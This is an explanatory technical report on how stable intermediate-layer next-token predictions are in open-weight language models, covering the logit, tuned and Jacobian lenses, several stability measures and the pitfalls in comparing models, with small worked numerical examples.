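# How stable intermediate-layer predictions are in open-weight language models of different sizes and designs

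## What is an intermediate-layer prediction?

An intermediate-layer prediction is the next word that a language model would predict if its computation stopped partway through. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could follow. It computes those probabilities in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which revises a long vector of numbers. Normally the model's output step converts only the last layer's vector into a prediction, but researchers can apply the same step to the vector from any earlier layer to get a provisional prediction. Doing this at every layer gives a prediction trajectory, which is the sequence of provisional predictions at one position in the text, from the first layer to the last.

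In some trajectories, the word the model finally predicts becomes the top candidate well before the last layer and stays there, while in others the top candidate keeps changing up to the last layer. Researchers need access to a model's internal states to see this difference, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### From token to probability

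The models in this report are decoder transformers, the design behind most systems that write text from left to right. The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Short common words are usually single tokens, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2.

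From there on, the vector changes by addition. Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward sublayer (also called the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer computes an output and adds it to the vector that was already there. With h_0 for the embedding and h_l for the vector after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling before each sublayer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as:

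h′_l = h_(l−1) + Attention_l(h_(l−1))

h_l = h′_l + FeedForward_l(h′_l)

h_l is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers up to layer l. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers pass information to one another only by adding to it and reading from it.

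After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (the final normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary token. This gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To produce text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

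The model does the same calculation at every position, so a ten-token prompt yields ten next-token predictions. For the first nine, the prompt already contains the actual next token. Each trajectory belongs to a single position.

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read an intermediate state is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding to it without any change:

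p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The prediction at layer l, p_l, is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, but most displays show only the most probable token, called the top-1 token. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, the method that produces these predictions, in *interpreting GPT* (August 2020), and Wang adapted it to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 in *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025).

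The final state is h_l, the state after layer l, plus everything the later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) expresses the model's output in this form and describes the logit lens as setting those later additions to zero. A logit-lens prediction after layer 12 of a 24-layer model is thus the output the model would give if layers 13 to 24 added nothing.

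Ordinary training scores only the final output, so intermediate-layer predictions need not make sense. They might still do so, mainly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Normalization aside, a token's logit is the dot product of the state with that token's row of W_U. If a layer adds a vector that points along the row for "Paris", the logit for "Paris" rises, and the increase remains unless a later layer cancels it.

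Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, identified one such addition in GPT-2 Medium. When they prompted the model for the capital of Poland, its top prediction was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. They traced the switch to the vector that layer 19's feed-forward sublayer added. They then inserted vectors of this kind into unrelated prompts, which repeated a few random words and a country's name in a fixed order and stopped just before the name was due again. The correct capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases, and its average rank rose from about tenth to third.

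nostalgebraist offered a further argument. A model could carry out the same computation while rotating its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, and the lens would then return gibberish. But because each layer only adds a correction to its input, the easiest thing for it to do is to leave the coordinate system alone. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. This makes smooth, readable trajectories plausible without guaranteeing them. The logit lens does in fact fail on some model families, which is why researchers have developed trained lenses that correct each layer's state before decoding it.

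### What the 2020 post saw in GPT-2

The original observations come mostly from the 48-layer version of GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters. nostalgebraist ran the model on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and found that the intermediate distributions gradually approached the final one, often coming close to it long before the last layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right part of speech or register, and later ones gave better guesses. For example, earlier layers continued "an aut" with "oreceptor", and later ones with the correct "oregressive". Predictions can also converge on a wrong token. After "model with 175", an early guess of "million" gave way to a comma, but the abstract has "billion".

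Some predictions formed late. In a sentence that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last layers, even though the model could have copied it from earlier in the sentence.

The post also reported that the input disappeared from the readings almost at once. After a single layer, the distribution was closer to the final output than to the input token, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Commenters objected that this divergence is not a true distance and gives different results in the two directions. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the initial change was much smaller, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of roughly 50,000. These findings came from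 a few passages examined by eye, so they show that the readings can make sense in GPT-2 but not how common each pattern is.

### One prompt, layer by layer

A more recent model shows a similar pattern, though its early-layer predictions are more erratic. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with the opening words of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* as input. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any layer has added to it, and layer 24 is the last layer. The table gives the top-1 token at two neighbouring positions.

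| After layer | "It was the best …" | "It was the best of …" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | best | of |
| 2 | best | a Chinese token, "live" |
| 5 | a Chinese token, "and the most" | them |
| 9 | damn | a Chinese token, "sighed" |
| 15 | a Chinese token, "and the most" | mine |
| 17 | -selling | possible |
| 18 | -case | poke |
| 19 | -selling | times |
| 21 | -of | times |
| 24 | of | times |

In the right-hand column, most readings before layer 19 are poor continuations, although "them" at layer 5 and "mine" at layer 15 would both be grammatical. "Times" is the top prediction from layer 19 onward. The left-hand column includes endings that go with "best", as in "best-selling" and "best-case", and reaches its final token only at the last layer. That last change, from "-of" to "of", is minor, but a count of top-1 changes weights it the same as the jump from "poke" to "times". This is one reason the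 choice of measure matters.

Stability here means agreement with the model's final output, even if that output differs from the original text. For example, after "It was the", the top token is "first" from layer 22 to the end, but Dickens wrote "best".

### What a reading does and does not establish

A reading is a projection of a vector onto the vocabulary. The model does not output it, and nobody computes it in normal use. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token. One reason is the geometry of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. The other dimensions can carry information between layers with little effect on the logits.

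Later layers do not necessarily use a word that can be read from an intermediate layer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". The intermediate step, "Texas", is readable at both the token "Dallas" and the last token of the prompt. The researchers replaced the component of the hidden state that represented one U.S. state with the component for another, for example replacing Texas with California, and let the remaining layers run. At the city token, this edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. At the last token, it did so in at most 8%, although the lens showed the state's name just as plainly there.

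The opposite also happened in the same experiment, with the model using information before the logit lens showed it. The successful edits at the city token were at layer 21, but the logit lens typically ranked the state's name among its top five words there only from layer 22. Zahedi and colleagues had found the name earlier with a Jacobian lens, which first corrects a layer's hidden state by the average effect that small changes in it have on the final hidden state. The test covers one small model and a narrow set of prompts, but one counterexample in each direction is enough to rule out treating a logit-lens trajectory as a transcript of the model's reasoning. To show that a model uses information, researchers need to change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

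### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward sublayer in some or all layers with a set of parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight MoE model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer. In each layer, the router multiplies the token's residual-stream vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and only the four experts with the highest scores run. The layer weights their outputs by a softmax over those four scores and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream.

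Such a model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion total parameters: 19.12 billion in the expert layers, 0.64 billion in attention, and 1.16 billion split between the embedding and the unembedding. The four experts used for each token, out of 32, hold about 2.39 billion. Adding attention and the unembedding, which OpenAI counts as active, gives 3.61 billion active parameters.

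The gap between total and active parameters makes it harder to say what a "larger" model is. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers with 128 experts in each and, like gpt-oss-20b, runs four per token. Its total of 116.8 billion parameters is more than five times that of gpt-oss-20b, but its active count of 5.1 billion is only about 1.4 times as high. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer MoE model with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. If stored knowledge is what matters, gpt-oss-20b should be compared with a dense model of 20 billion parameters; if computation per token matters, it should be compared with one of 4 billion. A comparison of trajectories has to state which basis it uses.

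The logit lens works the same way on gpt-oss-20b as on a dense model, because the experts all add their outputs to the same residual stream, which the unembedding converts to logits at the end. But neighbouring tokens in gpt-oss-20b may get their updates from different weights, which could make trajectories more or less steady.

The logit lens is harder to apply to some recent designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that have several parallel residual streams instead of one, four in the Flash version, with learned matrices that mix them between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. A researcher has to decide how to combine the streams into one vector before using a logit lens on such a model, and a different rule for combining them could give a different trajectory.

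For models with a single stream, the trajectory takes little compute to obtain and is easy to compare across sizes and designs. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether the stability of intermediate predictions changes as models get larger, or when a router sends each token through different experts. They can also test whether stability is related to reliability, in which case disagreement between layers, especially in smaller models, could warn that the final answer is wrong.

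## How is stability across layers measured?

Researchers measure stability in two main ways. They either follow the top-1 token from layer to layer and note when it changes, or compare each layer's whole distribution with the final one. The two approaches can disagree about the same trajectory, as a small example shows. Suppose a six-layer model is about to write the result of a sum, and its vocabulary has only three tokens: "7", "8" and "the". Its provisional predictions are:

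| After layer | "7" | "8" | "the" | Top-1 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .20 | .70 | the |
| 2 | .20 | .60 | .20 | 8 |
| 3 | .60 | .30 | .10 | 7 |
| 4 | .40 | .50 | .10 | 8 |
| 5 | .80 | .15 | .05 | 7 |
| 6 | .90 | .08 | .02 | 7 |

The model's answer is "7". That token takes the lead at layer 3, loses it at layer 4 and regains it at layer 5.

### Following the top token

A flip is a change of top-1 token between two consecutive layers. With t_l for the top-1 token after layer l, and L for the number of layers, three measures need nothing but the sequence of top tokens:

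number of flips = how many layers l from 2 to L have t_l ≠ t_(l−1)

first match = the smallest l with t_l = t_L

stabilization depth = the smallest l such that t_k = t_L for every k from l to L

The example has four flips, a first match at layer 3 and a stabilization depth of 5.

The number of flips doesn't show where they happen and, as the Dickens example showed, counts small and large changes equally. First match can be accidental, since a token may rank first briefly at an early layer and then lose that position. Stabilization depth excludes such accidents, but it depends heavily on the last few layers. If "8" had ranked first at layer 5, the depth would have been 6. Stabilization depth also doesn't describe the predictions before that point. A model that predicted "the" through layer 4 and "7" from layer 5 onward would also have a stabilization depth of 5, with one flip instead of four.

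The rest of the distribution can keep changing after the top-1 token has stabilized. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extend the definition of stability to any rank k by finding the layer from which the same token holds that rank. In one of their examples from the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token, "toy", is stable from layer 44, the second, "ball", from layer 45, and the third, "ribbon", from layer 46.

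The names for these measures vary from paper to paper. Lioubashevski and colleagues call the stabilization depth the saturation layer, while *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) calls it prediction depth. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) divides it by L − 1 and calls the result settling depth, a name that other researchers use for a measure based on whole distributions. "Flip rate" is ambiguous too. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) uses it for the average probability that the top-1 token changes at a given layer. The "decision flip rate" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) is the share of tokens whose top-1 prediction at a layer differs from the final one. In the example, the predictions at three layers (1, 2 and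 4) differ from the final one, but there are four flips.

Small differences in the rules also matter. Lioubashevski and colleagues require saturation to happen before the last layer, so a token that changes at the last layer has no saturation layer. They keep only tokens that saturate within the first 85% of layers, to study what happens afterwards. An average over those tokens would make a model look more stable than it is. Gupta and colleagues use a looser version of first match, which is the earliest layer at which the final token enters, for example, the top ten. They also record the last time the token crosses that threshold and find similar qualitative results.

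### Comparing whole distributions

The usual distance between two layers' predictions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To compute it for layer l, average the layer's distribution with the final one, m = ½(p_l + p_L), and compare the entropy of the average with the average of the entropies:

D_l = H(m) − ½H(p_l) − ½H(p_L), where H(p) = −Σ p log p

At layer 2 of the example, m is (.55, .34, .11). With logarithms to base 2, the entropies of m, p_2 and p_6 are 1.354, 1.371 and 0.541 bits, so D_2 = 1.354 − 0.685 − 0.271 ≈ 0.40 bits. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this divergence is the same in both directions. It is zero for identical distributions and, as *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes, never exceeds log 2. That limit equals 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), for any vocabulary size.

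Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, built the measure now usually called settling depth on this divergence. They first take its running minimum, the smallest value reached so far, and then find the first layer at which that minimum is no greater than a threshold g:

settling depth = the smallest l such that min(D_1, …, D_l) ≤ g

They mostly use a threshold of g = 0.5. They do not state the unit, but they also tried 0.75, which only makes sense in bits because the divergence cannot be that large in nats.

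The table gives the divergences for the example, together with three other measures that the following paragraphs explain.

| After layer | Divergence from final layer (bits) | Divergence from previous layer (bits) | Top-2 overlap with final layer | Cosine similarity of logits with final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .58 | – | ½ | −.95 |
| 2 | .40 | .19 | ½ or 1 (tie) | −.15 |
| 3 | .09 | .12 | 1 | .96 |
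| 4 | .21 | .03 | 1 | .69 |
| 5 | .01 | .13 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | .01 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the prediction settles at layer 2, even though the top-1 token there is "8", with a probability of .6, and flips three more times. This threshold is half the maximum divergence, which is loose enough to admit a distribution that favours a different answer from the final one. The settling depth also depends on the unit, because the divergence at layer 1 is 0.40 nats, so a threshold of 0.5 nats would put it at layer 1, where the model predicts "the".

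Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but it has no effect on the result. The running minimum is at or below g at layer l exactly when at least one divergence up to that layer is. The first layer where this holds is simply the first layer whose own divergence is at or below g. Settling depth is therefore a first crossing, and later departures do not change it. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the example settles at layer 3 (.09), even though the divergence rises to .21 at layer 4. A stricter rule would require every later layer to stay within the threshold as well:

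strict settling depth = the smallest l such that D_k ≤ g for every k from l to L

The strict rule gives layer 5 with a threshold of 0.1 bits but still gives layer 2 with 0.5 bits. It therefore corrects for later departures but not for a loose threshold.

The choice of distance measure can also change a study's conclusion. Chen and colleagues use settling depth to calculate what share of the tokens in a piece of reasoning settle late. They then correlate this share, the deep-thinking ratio, with accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the correlation was 0.87 when they measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 when they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They suggest that the Kullback–Leibler version is numerically unstable because early layers spread probability over many tokens whose probability later layers reduce almost to zero.

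Stability can also be measured by comparing each layer with its neighbour instead of with the final layer. *SAKED* (2026) does this for models that describe images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between adjacent layers as a stability score. In the example, the divergence is only .03 bits for the flip between layers 3 and 4, and .13 bits for the return to "7" at layer 5. This score does not require the final layer, so software could compute it while the model is still running. However, it can miss slow drift, because a prediction that moves a long way in many small steps gets a low divergence at each one.

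### Top-k overlap and cosine similarity

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most probable tokens at a layer that are also among the k most probable at the end:

overlap_l = |top-k tokens at layer l ∩ top-k tokens at layer L| / k

Studies usually set k to 5 or 10, but the example has only three tokens, so it uses k = 2. The final top two are "7" and "8", and the overlap is complete from layer 3 onward. It stays complete at layer 4, where the two have swapped places, because the measure ignores order. The measure can therefore show when the final candidates reach the top k, but not when one of them becomes the settled prediction.

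Cosine similarity treats the logits of the whole vocabulary as one long vector, z_l, and measures the angle between that vector and the final one:

similarity_l = (z_l · z_L) / (‖z_l‖ ‖z_L‖)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the similarity, so the similarity doesn't measure confidence. If each of a layer's logits were exactly half the final one, the similarity would be 1, but in the example the layer's distribution would be (.69, .21, .10) instead of (.90, .08, .02).

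Adding a constant to every logit has the opposite effect, changing the cosine but not the probabilities. Because the probabilities alone do not determine the cosine, the table uses logits shifted so that each layer's average is zero. If the logits were instead the logarithms of the probabilities, the similarity at layer 1 would be .43 rather than −.95, for the same prediction.

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the cosine similarity of hidden states, the cosine similarity of logits and the top-10 overlap. It uses the logit similarity to score how well a model suits early exit (stopping at an intermediate layer). In Qwen2-7B, logit similarity was low or negative through most layers, while the overlap rose in later layers. In gpt-oss-20b, logit similarity was steadily high, while the overlap fluctuated. Wei and colleagues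 take the gpt-oss-20b pattern to mean that the model calibrates its probabilities early. Cosine similarity cannot establish that, because it ignores the scale of the logits and depends on any offset they share. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, it also mostly reflects tokens that have almost no chance of being chosen.

Different measures can even rank the same two models in opposite orders. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, applied three criteria to mixture-of-experts models working through multi-step tasks:

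- the layer at which the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the final distribution falls below half its maximum;
- the layer at which the top-5 overlap exceeds 0.3;
- the layer after which updates to the residual stream reinforce its current direction instead of opposing it.

On coding tasks, Qwen3-30B-Instruct met these criteria at 92%, 94% and 42% of its depth, and GLM-4.5-Air at 70%, 85% and 74%. GLM-4.5-Air matures earlier by both measures of prediction but later by the residual-stream measure. The first two criteria are not strict. The half-maximum threshold depends on how far off the worst layer was, and for a single token, an overlap above 0.3 requires only two shared candidates out of five.

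### Classes of trajectory

A single number per token doesn't show how the prediction changes from layer to layer, so some researchers sort these trajectories into types. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit rules for doing this. The paper studies TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of a table after seeing labelled examples. TabPFN-3 predicts one of a few classes instead of a vocabulary token, but the rules also apply to language models because they need only a sequence of top predictions.

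TabPFN-3 has 24 layers for this step, numbered 0 to 23. Gong and colleagues compare the predictions at layers 9 and 13 with the final one at layer 23, and count changes over all the layers:

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Early-stable | Layer 9 matches the final prediction, with at most one change in total |
| Transient switch | Layer 9 matches the final prediction, with two or more changes in total |
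| Intermediate switch | Layer 9 does not match, but layer 13 does |
| Late switch | Layers 9 and 13 agree with each other but not with the final prediction |
| Multi-switch | Layers 9, 13 and 23 all give different predictions |

An early-stable prediction cannot change after layer 9, because leaving the final class and returning to it would take two changes. The rules don't use the correct answer, so they describe only stability. Across 105,801 test rows from 272 datasets, 72.2% of predictions were early-stable, 15.8% transient, 5.3% intermediate, 5.8% late and 1.0% multi-switch. Moving the two reference layers by one position changed each share by less than one percentage point.

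Some of the labels' names can be misleading. A prediction that changes twice before layer 9 and never again counts as a transient switch, even if it never left the final class after reaching it. The multi-switch label requires three different predictions at the reference layers, however many times the prediction changes, so it can never apply to a yes/no question.

The reference layers also have to be chosen carefully in a model with a different number of layers. Layers 9 and 13 are the tenth and fourteenth of 24, which corresponds to positions 2.5 and 3.5 in the six-layer example. The example's class depends on how these positions are rounded. It is an intermediate switch with reference layers 2 and 3, a late switch with 2 and 4, and a transient switch with 3 and 4. Rounding matters less in real language models because they have more layers, but their predictions often form later than those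 of TabPFN-3. The reference layers would then have to be later too, or most tokens would fall into the same class.

### What makes models hard to compare

The six open-weight models that Hu studied have between 24 and 36 layers. A stabilization depth of 20 is most of the way through a 24-layer model but just over halfway through a 36-layer one, so researchers usually compare relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, offer some support for this. They trained linear maps from every layer of a shallower Qwen model to every layer of a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best.

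Flip counts are harder to adjust for depth. If a deeper model goes through the same sequence of predictions as a shallower one in smaller steps, it has the same total number of flips but fewer per layer. If the readings are mostly noise, the total grows with depth while the rate per layer stays the same. Dividing by the number of layers corrects for depth in the second case, but in the first it makes the deeper model look more stable, so a comparison should report both the total and the rate per layer.

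Differences in logit scale also make models harder to compare, because some models produce sharper distributions than others at every layer. Multiplying every logit in the example by the same positive number preserves all the rankings, so the flips, first match, stabilization depth and top-2 overlap do not change. However, the settling depth can change. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, it is layer 1 if all logits are halved, layer 2 if they are unchanged and layer 3 if they are doubled. Two models could therefore differ in settling depth only because one produces sharper distributions.

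A Hugging Face forum discussion, *Cross-architectural runtime probability dynamics in transformer LLMs*, shows how the scale of a model's logits can affect measures based on probabilities. The original poster measured how concentrated the layer-by-layer distributions were in eight models with 70 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and found two clearly separate groups. Another participant suggested rescaling each model's logits so that all the models had the same average entropy. After this correction, GPT-2 and Phi-1.5 changed groups, and the original poster withdrew the claim that the measure directly captured internal dynamics. This is an informal result on small models, but the check takes little compute and applies to any measure based on probabilities.

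Vocabulary size is another problem covered in the same discussion. It ranged from about 32,000 to 152,000 tokens in those models. Maximum entropy is log V for a vocabulary of V tokens, so comparing entropies across models requires dividing each by its model's log V. The maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence does not depend on vocabulary size, but a larger vocabulary can still affect both the measured divergence and flips because it can contain more near-duplicate tokens among which the top prediction can move.

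Results also depend on which token positions researchers read. Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages at random points, Kim and colleagues read only the position where a multiple-choice answer appears, and Chen and colleagues average over every token of a generated solution. Gupta and colleagues found that models predict punctuation and function words such as "the" at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. A model that writes more of these tokens can therefore appear to settle earlier, even if it processes each word the same way. When Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at different reasoning levels, a smaller share of tokens settled late at the higher levels, although the weights were identical. They suggest that longer reasoning spreads the work over more tokens, and warn that the share may not be comparable across models or modes.

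Finally, a study can consider all tokens or only the permitted answers. Kim and colleagues apply the softmax to the logits of the answer labels alone, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) counts flips between "yes" and "no" for questions about images. Restricting the example to "7" and "8" turns the sequence of top predictions into 8, 8, 7, 8, 7, 7, which has three flips instead of four. When the final top-1 token is a permitted answer, the restriction can lower the stabilization depth but never raise it, since a token that ranks first in the whole vocabulary also ranks first among the permitted answers. The number of permitted answers also affects the flip rate. If each layer picked an answer at random, consecutive layers would differ half the time with two answers, three quarters of the time with four, and almost always with a full vocabulary. A flip rate of one half could therefore indicate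 pure noise on yes/no questions but considerable stability over a full vocabulary.

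## Do the readings reflect the model or the reading method?

All the measures so far are calculated from the distribution at each layer, which depends on the lens as well as the model. If a middle layer represents the same information in different directions from those the unembedding uses, the logit lens can show a change in the top-1 token even though nothing about the answer has changed.

A state of only two numbers is enough to show this. Suppose the unembedding row for "7" is (1, 0) and the row for "8" is (0, 1), so that the two numbers are simply the two logits, leaving out normalization. After layer 3 of six, the state is (1, 2), and the logit lens returns "8". The model's answer is "7", which could come about in two ways that have nothing to do with the prompt:

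- Layers 4 to 6 add (3, 0) to every state. The final state is (4, 2).
- Layers 4 to 6 swap the two numbers in every state. The final state is (2, 1).

The logit lens shows a flip in both cases, even though anyone who knew about the constant or the swap could have read "7" from the state after layer 3.

### Failures on older models

The clearest evidence of such errors comes from models released in 2021 and 2022. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample passage. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top-1 token was often the input token in more than half the layers. If the input token differs from the final prediction, such a reading puts the stabilization depth in the second half of the model, even if the model computed its prediction earlier.

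They also measured the lens's bias by averaging each vocabulary token's probability over many positions in a text, once with the lens at a given layer and once with the final output, and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. The logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while even the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

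This kind of bias makes it hard to interpret a trajectory as the model gradually settling on a prediction. If the lens assigns "the" too low a probability at layer 10 on nearly every prompt, that probability will predictably rise in later layers. The rise then reflects the lens's usual error at layer 10 and carries little information about the prompt.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both of the problems in the two-number example. Its derivation starts from the exact expression for the final output, in which R_l is the sum of everything that the layers after l add:

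p_L = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l + R_l))

If R_l is far from zero on average, as with (3, 0) above, the logit lens leaves out a part of the computation that is the same for every prompt. The first correction therefore replaces R_l with a learned constant vector, b_l.

A constant cannot undo a swap. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions in which states vary most drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such large variance that they dominate the rest. The second correction is a learned matrix, A_l, that converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer:

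tuned_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Each layer has its own affine map, made up of a matrix A_l and a constant b_l. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, not the model, to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of tuned_l from the model's final distribution. The map starts out as the logit lens (A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero), and Belrose and colleagues trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output, right or wrong, so learning facts that the model doesn't know would not improve the match.

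On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better. A map trained for one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers, with modestly worse predictions. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. These results suggest that the maps mostly capture how a model arranges its information, which changes slowly with depth and remains after fine-tuning.

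### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

A lens trained to match the final output can also show an answer that the model has not yet computed. Suppose a state contains "Mars" and later layers will use it to work out that the answer is "red". If "Mars" usually leads to "red" in such contexts, training pushes the lens to convert "Mars" to "red", so the reading is "red" before the model has computed it.

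In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic raised the objection that readings may reflect the method rather than the model. They compared three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, using a prompt that required the steps "color", "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. The logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58%, then "Mars" and "red". Their own Jacobian lens returned "color", "Mars" and "red" in order. All three lenses read the same states, but a count of flips would differ for each.

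The tuned lens did better than the logit lens in the first third of the model because of b_l, a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt. In those layers, the matrix A_l was close to the identity, and removing b_l made the two lenses' readings almost the same. Such a constant can keep the same common tokens ranked highest through many early layers, which would look like stability.

A tuned lens estimates how early an affine map can recover the model's final prediction. An engineer planning an early exit needs that estimate, so skipping ahead is not an error for that purpose. The lens is less suitable for finding out whether the model represented another answer first, because the map may have removed that answer from the reading.

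### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues used in their experiment on U.S. states, relies on the average effect of small changes instead of training on the final output. The paper appeared in July 2026 together with Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers. For a model whose states have d numbers, the procedure is as follows:

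1. Run the model on a text and store the state at every layer and position.
2. Choose one of the d numbers in the final state. Use backpropagation, the derivative calculation that also underlies training, to find how much that number would change, at the same position and all later ones, for a small change in each number of h_l.
3. Repeat this for all d numbers. The results form a d × d matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
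4. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer, J_l.
5. To read a new state, multiply it by J_l and apply the model's own normalization and unembedding.

In symbols, with t for the position of the state and t′ for the position of the effect:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) over texts and over all t′ ≥ t

jacobian_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h_l))

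If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the state before the last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

The average is meant to separate what a state generally makes the model likely to write from its effect in one context. Because the average includes later positions, the top token is not strictly a prediction of the next token. It may be a word that the model would use several tokens later, or only if asked. In the "Mars" example, the two flips shown by the Jacobian lens are steps in a calculation rather than changes of answer.

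In the two-number example, this lens can correct for later layers that swap the numbers. The derivatives reflect the swap, so the lens returns "7". It cannot correct for later layers that add (3, 0) to every state. That addition doesn't depend on the state, so it doesn't affect the derivatives, and the lens returns "8", as the logit lens does.

A causal lens and one trained on correlations are also more alike than they seem. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear readout, with errors that depend on how nonlinear the later layers are and how far the states are from Gaussian. If the states were exactly Gaussian, the average derivative of a function would equal the slope of its best linear fit, so differentiation and regression would give the same matrix.

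Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

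The lenses ranked in the reverse order on how well they matched the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens matched it best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst, diverging more than even the logit lens through most of the model. Stabilization depth and settling depth both measure agreement with the final output, so the Jacobian lens is poorly suited to measuring them, even though it best exposes intermediate concepts.

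In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, every pair of lenses almost always gave different top-1 tokens. Barez and colleagues found the Jacobian lens useful in that model from about 38% to 92% of the depth. If open-weight models behave similarly, a flip count over all layers includes a long stretch where the top token depends mainly on which lens is used.

### Does the Jacobian lens need a large model?

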